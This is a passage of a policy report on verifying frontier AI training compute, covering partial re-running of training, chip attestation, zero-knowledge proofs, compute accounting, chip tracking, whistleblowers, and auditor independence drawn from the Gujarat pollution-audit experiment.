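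Heim and colleagues propose using classifiers in that limited role. The cloud company would list the few machine configurations that can train a frontier model and collect examples of different jobs on each. It would then ask customers to declare what they were doing, compare the declarations with the classifier's output, and investigate when the two disagreed or the classifier was unsure.

According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work when the customer is trying to disguise a job. Disguising a job would probably slow the training, which is some deterrent, but a developer with a valuable secret might accept the delay. Reinforcement learning is hard to identify even when the developer is honest, because the model's attempts at tasks may look very similar to serving customers to an outside observer. A classifier built on older training jobs could miss a large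 part of the compute that regulators now want to count.

### Re-running parts of the run

The verifier gets much stronger evidence by repeating some of the training and comparing the results. It does not need to repeat all of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training of scientific models, uses a procedure that builds on an earlier idea called proof-of-learning:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. At the start of each, it saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters and the other values that the training software needs to continue. It also records which data the segment used and the parameters at its end.
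2. The developer publishes a hash of these files, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. From then on, it can't replace a checkpoint unnoticed.
3. A random draw selects the segments to check. The random number must not exist until after the hash is public, so that the developer cannot prepare only the segments that the verifier will see.
4. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint of each selected segment, repeats the training steps on the recorded data and compares its result with the developer's.

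The two results will rarely match exactly because chips add numbers in varying order, and each order gives slightly different rounding errors. *SciCheck* therefore measures how far apart the results are relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

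1 − (1 − f)^k

Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The table gives the chance of detection for several values.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
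| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the size of the run. A hundred checks work as well for a run with 100,000 segments as for one with 10,000, so the verifier can reduce the computation it has to do by asking for shorter segments. The 50,000-chip run took 120 million chip-hours. If the developer divides it into 10,000 segments of about 14 minutes, 100 checks take 1.2 million chip-hours, or 50 days on 1,000 chips. With segments a tenth as long, the checks take five days on the same 1,000 chips.

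Shorter segments mean more checkpoints, and each one is large. A checkpoint for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 5 terabytes if the software keeps three 32-bit numbers for each parameter. Ten thousand checkpoints would take up about 50 petabytes, and 100,000 would take up about 500. In *SciCheck*, the developer saves space by running the random draw after each pass through the data and deleting the segments it did not select. Developers often train large language models on most of the data only once, so they would have to run the draw more than once per pass.

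The formula gives a lower chance of detection when a developer concentrates its cheating in one place. A developer that declares half the compute it used has to present a chain of checkpoints that reaches the final model in half the steps. At least one segment must then contain a change that the declared steps can't produce, but there may be only one. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 100 random checks find it only 1% of the time. The verifier should therefore always re-run the opening segment, confirm that each segment begins exactly where the previous one ended, and look closely at any segment with an unusually large change in the parameters. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running as an unsolved research problem.

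Re-running training steps also doesn't show how much compute the developer used to generate synthetic data or the attempts in reinforcement learning. If the scheme counts that work, the developer has to record it in the same way and the verifier has to re-run samples of it.

#### A prototype on language models

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a version of this method on real language-model training. Their software runs next to the training program and, for every step, stores a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the parameters before and after. It also replays about 1% of the steps on the developer's own chips. An outsider can check the resulting signed chain of records on an ordinary processor, without seeing the training method.

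Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main tests, the system lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. They then secretly added, removed or exchanged training texts. The system caught these changes almost every time once they were large enough to corrupt a model, by the standards of earlier research. In another test, they tried to alter a finished model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint revealed every attempt they report.

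This is good evidence that the recording adds little overhead, but the tests were tiny by frontier standards. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead over 100 million tokens, which for the 2-billion-parameter model takes around 10^18 FLOP, about 80 million times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP. They also designed the system for researchers who want others to trust their published results, and they assumed that the trainer can't copy, forge or modify a scrambled checking program on their own machine. A wealthy developer with expert engineers and a reason to cheat would be a much greater threat to that assumption than a university laboratory. The theoretical version uses a cryptographic proof instead of the scrambled program, but Liu and Sharma chose the scrambled program because it is faster, even though it gives weaker protection.

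#### Keeping code and data secret

A verifier that does the re-running itself needs the developer's code, data and parameters, which competitors would like to steal. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides help to guard. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, sets out a fuller design. Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic between machines and send the verifier only hashes of it, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. When the verifier selects a sample, the developer loads it into a sealed environment with no outside connection, which re-runs the work and releases only the result that both sides agreed on in advance. The draft's author thinks acceptance depends on keeping the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

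Recording the traffic also means that the developer no longer decides alone what goes into the record, so to fake a run it would have to create false traffic as well as false checkpoints. But the recording device must be trustworthy. Cankaya and colleagues split the optical signal passively so that each side can examine its own copy, which avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. That is cheap compared with a frontier training run, so a scheme could reasonably pay for a demonstration device before deciding on its rules.

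### Attestation by the chips

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. Nvidia's H100 and recent data-centre processors from Intel and AMD can do this as part of a feature called confidential computing, which runs a customer's work in a protected area where the machine's owner cannot read or change it. The chip measures the program in that area and signs the measurement with a key from the manufacturer. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm that a certain program ran, without seeing the data.

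Developers could in principle use it to prove that they ran approved training software that counts its own steps. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is the organisers' summary of a May 2026 workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development, where the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. The summary reports that current versions are generally impractical for training or running the largest models, whose parameters take up several terabytes. They also offer limited protection against anyone who can physically tamper with the machine, including the company under inspection if the machine is in its own data centre. The verifier must also trust the chip maker and its handling of the keys.

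An older idea is to count operations inside the chip. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a complete system in which chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and governments would track chips through the supply chain. Erben and colleagues believe this system could be highly effective against both under-reporting and undeclared runs, but they say the technology doesn't exist yet and the system would need a joint effort by governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

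Later designs move the counting to a separate device. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a second processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all the data that enters or leaves it. It could count operations without double-counting, and its owners could update it when the rules changed. Baker and colleagues think that some network devices of this general kind could go into existing data centres, while the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. Ansari sees two open problems: the whole design depends on one processor, and no published work has measured how much it would slow the AI chip.

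The quickest alternative is to use the performance counters already in the H100, which record operations, memory access and power. Ansari considers this suitable for cooperative companies under domestic rules but the weakest option against a determined cheat. Engineers built the counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to be in enough of the world's chips. A scheme that starts in 2027 could therefore not rely on them until the 2030s.

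### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. Unlike attestation, it doesn't rely on a chip maker, but producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced a reply. It developed the system with researchers at the cryptography company StarkWare and the technical universities EPFL and MIT. A company publishes a fingerprint of its model's parameters, which stay secret, and attaches a proof to each reply. Anybody with the fingerprint can then confirm that the reply came from that model.

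The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes around 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

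FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, works only with mixture-of-experts models, and does not hide the model's design. Its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, but companies normally serve models that calculate with decimals, so the two can give different replies. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, adds that FlashProve does not check the model's random choice of words and would accept a reply that someone had cut short.

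FlashProve can prove which model produced a reply, but not how that model was trained. A developer could use ten times its declared compute and still produce a valid proof for every reply. The system becomes useful to a certification scheme once a verifier has checked the training run. The scheme can then put the resulting model's fingerprint on the certificate, and proofs can confirm that customers are getting that model. The developer wouldn't need to prove every reply. If the verifier asked for proofs of one reply in a thousand, chosen after the replies were produced, the extra work would be about 7% to 9% of the work normally needed to produce all thousand.

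Anthropic also sees a use in checking commitments about computing capacity, according to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026). Proofs of replies could help show that a company did some of the customer work it declared, but they don't tie that work to particular chips. In *FlashProve-Next*, the independent researcher Song (2026) states the same limit for a related system, whose proofs show that the company holds a valid record of the computation but not which GPU did what.

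Song's system reduces the work of proving by checking only a random sample of each computation, so it has the same trade-off as re-running segments. At the default setting it takes 315 samples, and a company could skip almost half of a computation without failing the check. Reducing that share to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

#### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than a model's reply because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the state left by earlier ones (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports proving times for VeriLoRA, a system that proves individual steps of a light form of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes two to four minutes on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio,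 proving every step of a 100-day run would take the same chips about 270 years.

Some newer systems look much faster because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces a certificate in 41 to 59 seconds, and the time does not grow with the number of training steps, because it proves only a single evaluation of the finished model. The certificate therefore supports a claim about the outcome of training but cannot show how many steps the developer took or how much compute they used. A scheme that accepts "proofs of training" should check whether a proof covers the outcome or the amount of training.

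In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that the high overhead comes from the design of current systems and is avoidable. In their design, the developer commits to a private description of the training before it starts. During the run, the system observes the traffic between machines and publishes hashes of intermediate results. Proofs then cover the starting point, steps throughout the run, and agreed rules such as a limit on total compute. These proofs would apply to the arithmetic the chips actually perform rather than a whole-number approximation of it. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang expect the design to slow training by less than 10%.

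The proposal by Peigné and colleagues is so far only a design. They list 13 unsolved problems and estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips. They also limit the design to the pre-training of dense models, so it doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models or the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. In the meantime, a scheme that checks more than whether the paperwork is consistent will have to re-run samples of the training, and developers will have to trust either the verifier or a sealed machine with their code and data.

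## Finding compute use that nobody declared

A verifier can test a declared run by re-running parts of it, using the company's checkpoints, code and stated compute total. The verifier has none of these for an undeclared run, and so has to show that the company had no chips free to do it. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes the same distinction when it inspects civil nuclear sites, checking both whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues started from this distinction in their work on AI.

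No verifier can be certain that all compute use has been declared, so somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. With AI compute, the verifier can at least express the remaining doubt as an amount of compute and compare it with the threshold.

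### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the compute a company had with the uses it can demonstrate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that none of its jobs contributed to a run above the threshold, and that together the jobs account for the full capacity of its data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a data centre's operator can then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

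1. The verifier lists every chip the company owns or rents, with its type and location.
2. It multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period to get the available chip-hours.
3. It subtracts each use that it has confirmed, including time when chips stood idle.
4. It examines whatever is left.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-class chips for a year, which gives it 876 million chip-hours. Its accounts might look like this:

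| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 350 | 40% | Checkpoints and re-run samples |
| Serving customers | 300 | 34% | Billing records and network traffic |
| Smaller experiments | 120 | 14% | Job logs and code |
| Idle | 62 | 7% | Power meters |
| Unexplained | 44 | 5% | None |

An unexplained 5% of these chips' yearly compute is enough for a large training run, though a gap that size would look acceptable in many audits. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, the chips do about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. 5% of that is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. 5% of the chips' time is also more than the roughly 31 million chip-hours Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

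Even this figure may be too low. A skilled team might reach 55% utilisation on a hidden run, which would raise the total to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and using an 8-bit number format could nearly double that. The verifier should therefore convert unexplained chip-hours into FLOP at the best rate the company could plausibly achieve, even if its average rate is much lower.

The company can also hide compute in the rows the verifier has accepted. If it overstates the time spent serving customers by 5%, it frees 15 million chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A hidden run could therefore be as large as the unexplained remainder plus every overstatement the checks could have missed. Reported idle time deserves particular suspicion because idle chips produce no output to examine. Power meters can help, since an idle chip draws much less power than one used for training.

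### How precise the audit must be

At the same speed and utilisation, about 800 H100s running for a year do 10^25 FLOP. To rule out an undeclared run of that size, the verifier must account for what all but a few hundred of the company's chips were doing that year. The more chips the company has, the smaller the share that can go unexplained.

| H100-class chips | Compute in a year | Unexplained share equal to 10^25 FLOP | Unexplained share equal to 10^26 FLOP |
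|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 8% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

The bottom row is the realistic one for a leading developer. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts Anthropic's compute use at the end of 2025 at roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. An audit that left 5% of that compute unexplained could miss a run of more than 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

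Physical measurements alone are unlikely to reach the precision in the table. In principle, the verifier can estimate total operations by multiplying a chip's power use at each moment by its energy efficiency and adding up the results. But efficiency varies with the kind of calculation, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it was training Llama 3. In the 100,000-chip example, 1% of the year's compute is more than 10^25 FLOP.

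The same power reading may fit two different jobs, and a dishonest company could declare the one that involves less computing per server. Baker and colleagues would accept only explanations that, taken together, make efficient use of the servers. That can make honest companies with inefficient software look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation and the company achieved 40%, a fifth of the estimated compute appears to be missing. Counting chip-hours avoids this false alarm, but then the verifier has to check that each declared job needed as many chip-hours as the company claims.

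More frequent audits help only if the verifier adds each audit's unexplained compute to the total from earlier ones. The 100,000 chips do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP each quarter, so 3% unexplained is just below the EU threshold. A company that hid 3% every quarter could still accumulate 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP over the year. It could also split a run between unexplained time at a known site and chips at a secret one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting lower limits for each check, perhaps half the overall threshold, which in this example would allow only about 400 chips' worth of unexplained compute at known sites.

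The verifier can reduce the problem by making some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links outside it. Such a group can receive questions and send text, but it can't efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train with other groups. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips served customers in such groups, the verifier would have to look for 800 missing chips among the other 40,000, and the permitted share would rise from 0.8% to 2%. The slow links would not stop the grouped chips from secretly generating synthetic data, which needs little communication.

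The distribution of the unexplained hours also matters. Forty-four million chip-hours in scattered gaps of a few minutes would be hard to combine into one run, but about the same total from 5,000 neighbouring chips whose use was unexplained for a whole year would be a serious finding. Baker and colleagues propose asking for clarification first, then investigating the site or team more closely, and using more intrusive methods only if doubt remains.

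At frontier scale, current methods cannot support a certificate that no undeclared run exceeded 10^25 FLOP. A scheme could honestly certify a higher limit and publish how much compute it could not account for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board rightly lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers can check now or soon, but a check accurate enough to show how a company divides its compute can still miss a large run.

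### Finding the chips

This arithmetic depends on the first step, listing every chip. If the company leaves 10,000 chips off the list, the accounts can still balance while those chips complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can train one model together and few companies make the chips. The record would start at the factory, or with a company's declaration for chips already in use. Inspectors or cameras would then confirm that the chips stayed in place.

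Chips often change hands several times after Nvidia sells them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) trace these sales through server builders, a few large distributors and a much more scattered network of resellers. They rate the effectiveness of export document checks as low, since sellers can forge papers or hide behind obscure corporate structures. Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers typically re-export chips through a shell company in a third country, sometimes 10,000 at a time.

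Response times could help confirm where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the time this takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly, though it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could also fake its location. They also rate highly the cruder method of demanding at short notice that the owner send back randomly chosen chips.

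The United States may soon require some of this for exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House China committee describes the bill as requiring location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee's version does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepts some existing security practices instead. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. Export rules would not cover the chips that American developers use at home, so a certification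 scheme would have to ask chip makers for those sales records or make members authorise their release.

#### Who is renting

A developer can also train on chips that it doesn't own. To count those chips, the verifier needs cloud companies to know who their customers are. The US Commerce Department took a large step in this direction on 19 November 2026 with a rule on remote access to AI chips. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk puts the limit at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. In a year at 40% utilisation, that many chips would do 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

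The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, and covers access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

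This kind of customer check would give a certification scheme a list of rented chips to compare with a developer's declaration, but it wouldn't show what the customer runs on them. ChinaTalk also points out that the American rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States and exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content. Intermediaries may also conceal the real user. Prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and faces allegations that it helped supply restricted ones to China. A scheme should therefore require each member to declare its subsidiaries and every cloud account they use, and then ask the cloud companies which accounts the member and its subsidiaries use.

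#### Looking from outside and going inside

Satellite images and power records can reveal large data centres without the owner's help, and can show that a declared site is too big for the chips listed there. They are less useful for identifying who uses a site. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's tracking to estimate that data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added capacity equal to about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026, but it can describe the tenants only as likely Chinese.

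Small sites are easier to miss. With their servers and cooling, 800 H100s draw about a megawatt, as do many ordinary industrial buildings. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that a compute rental company found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop in rural America. The example shows that a building's exterior may reveal little about what is inside, although nobody was hiding these servers from an inspector.

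An inspector who enters the building can compare serial numbers with the registry. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and rate remote video lower because a company could stage the scene or generate it with AI. Inspectors can also be deceived in person. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers took the place of missing servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who accompanies them and to test whether the equipment works.

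Such tests can use a random sample. If 5,000 of the 100,000 listed chips are missing or fake, testing 100 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 800 are missing or fake, the chance falls to 55%, and the inspector needs about 300 tests to raise it to 91%. Sampling from the company's list cannot find chips that the company never listed.

#### People who know

Employees may notice undeclared compute use that meters and inspectors miss. A large AI project usually involves hundreds of people, and a secret data centre also needs builders, suppliers, accountants and maintenance staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods that are ready to use. They cite American securities regulation, where tips contributed to fines of at least about $2 billion in 2023.

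A simple hotline may not be enough if the company monitors its staff's computers. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office controlled by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. During the visit, employees could also compare the company's declarations with what they know of their own work. An engineer who doesn't know about a hidden run may still notice that the declaration lists twice as many chips for her project as it had.

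The absence of a report is weaker evidence, because a company can divide the work so that few people see the whole project, choose loyal staff for the sensitive parts, and tell the rest that they are working on something else. A hidden run may also need fewer human accomplices if AI agents do more of the engineering. For this reason, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these programmes unclear.

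Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed and sent to the House, would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for export violations and ban retaliation, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill does not cover a company that lies to a certifier about domestic training. A private scheme has no fines to share, so it would need its own reward fund. Its members would also have to promise not to enforce secrecy agreements against staff who report to the verifier.

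### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Compute accounting has had a more ambitious purpose since September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. On 10 November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed as the first step verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute, with separate audited figures for AI research and development, safety research and serving outside customers.

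Dean and Larsen published a more detailed version a week later. Their two illustrations show a company before and after it moves compute away from research that makes models more capable:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
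| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each disclosure would also give an estimated error rate, list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category. Dean and Larsen propose first placing the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving it to financial filings or another channel where a false statement carries real liability.

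Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on the auditor checking both how the company divides its visible compute and whether it has hidden compute, because a company can get around almost any rule by using chips that nobody monitors.

This is obvious for a cap on research compute, and Lifland extends it to less obvious cases. Suppose a rule makes companies wait three months before their own researchers can use a new model. The auditor has to check that no internal job runs the model, and that the company isn't having it do research through a supposed outside customer and then using the results. A rule that requires a safeguard on every model has a similar weakness if the company can switch the safeguard off on hidden chips.

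Lifland has another reason to want limits on research as well as on training runs. If a rule delays only large runs, researchers will keep finding better algorithms. Those improvements would accumulate, and could spread to competitors before a run gets approval or produce a sudden jump once it does.

The argument about hidden compute is convincing for rules that forbid something, but it supports compute accounting more strongly than it supports full disclosure. To enforce a ban on large undeclared runs, the auditor needs to know that each job was not such a run, but does not need to decide whether an experiment was safety research. Lifland also accepts that publication is less essential than verification. Some rules require even less information. Baker and colleagues observe that a limit on how many chips a company owns requires only a complete inventory, and that a rule obliging a company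 to do something, such as run a particular test, requires only proof that it did so.

Besides putting work in the wrong category, a company could do research on another firm's chips or through another firm's models, which its own accounts would not show. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak for a real slowdown, when companies would have much more to gain from cheating, but they think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. An error of that size may be tolerable when a company reports a drop from 66% to 20%. In the 100,000-chip example, however, 6% of the year's compute is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could still hide a large training run in a disclosure accurate enough to show a slowdown.

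Lifland wants companies to begin slowing down as soon as possible, but Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They would first define the level of automated AI research that counts as dangerous. They still want work on transparency and verification to start now, because without it nobody could carry out a slowdown if one became necessary. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that competitors who agree on a joint cap run a legal risk, because a court might treat the cap as an agreement to restrict output. A company that only reports its own allocation has made no such agreement.

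### Surveillance and government power

Tracking every large collection of chips gives somebody a great deal of knowledge, and perhaps control. Critics raised this objection to Plan A, a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would both know where all AI chips are, and some called it a global panopticon. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander replies that the United States already regulates controlled medicines in a similar way. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and protect their stock, and most people hardly notice.

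Alexander adds that the rules would not cover ordinary devices. An H100 costs about $40,000. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

The comparison works well for registering factories and data centres, which are few and belong to large companies. It works less well for two other parts of the plan. Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips remotely, while drug inspectors have no such power over the medicine in a patient's home. The medicine system also records each patient's prescriptions in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Alexander considers this tolerable, but people who worry about surveillance could reasonably cite it as an example of what they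 fear.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges that some methods of verifying compute could also enable far-reaching monitoring and control of chips. It suggests designs in which the owner shares data only when they choose to prove something, and the regulator has no remote access. That suits a certification scheme, whose members can leave, but it offers less protection if governments or large customers require the certificate to do business. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to projects that use thousands of chips, and would require several parties to approve any action that shuts chips down. Fist and colleagues worry that a new regulatory system could concentrate power in a few companies.

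The risk to ordinary users comes mainly from the row for serving customers. To show that 300 million chip-hours went to customers, a company needs records of what it processed. Dean and Larsen's logs would include the customer's account and, unless the customer has an agreement that nothing will be stored, the text of the exchange. Baker and colleagues list ways to limit the exposure, such as deleting the records after a few days, keeping them in the customer's own country, or storing only a small random sample. Small customers could be exempt and only confirm their use. But a small customer might not notice if the company answered with a smaller model than it declared, which would free chips for something else. Stronger privacy here would therefore leave more of the company's compute unverified.

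## Choosing, paying and admitting the verifiers

A verifier that can count chips and re-run training steps is useful only if it reports what it finds. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, then decides whether to rehire it the next year. An auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts others. Even without bribery, a developer with an awkward gap in its chip-hours could ask several verifiers how they treat such gaps, then hire the most lenient.

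Credit ratings give some evidence of this pressure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Reforms have mostly left companies paying the firms that assess them. In 2002 the US Congress put the auditors of public companies under an oversight board, but it did not make companies change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of this. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of when they wrote, the audited party hired the auditor.

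### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The plants that Duflo and colleagues studied hired certified private firms. The rules included many of the protections that people propose for such schemes. The state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could expel firms that filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while taking all the readings at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

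Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups in 2009. One group kept the old system. For the other they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
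4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the researchers had plants in both groups back-checked. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, compared with 59% in the back-checks. They also reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

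The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better auditors. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, while back-checks put 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's habit of mainly punishing extreme violations, which meant that honest reports changed a plant's behavior when they were likely to lead to penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where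 a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee without doing more work, or pass part of the fee back to the plant. Back-checks alone are weak if the plant still chooses its auditor, because lenient auditors still win business. A scheme that copies only the central fund is unlikely to achieve close to an 80% improvement.

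The study lasted two years, and the back-checkers might have begun colluding with auditors after that. The study tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked for similar patterns in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers to large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when the same individuals had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, or when it was all male. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned auditors at random, so the auditors who reported fewer violations may have visited factories that had fewer. But it covers far more places, and it suggests that the choice of individual auditors matters as well as the choice of firm.

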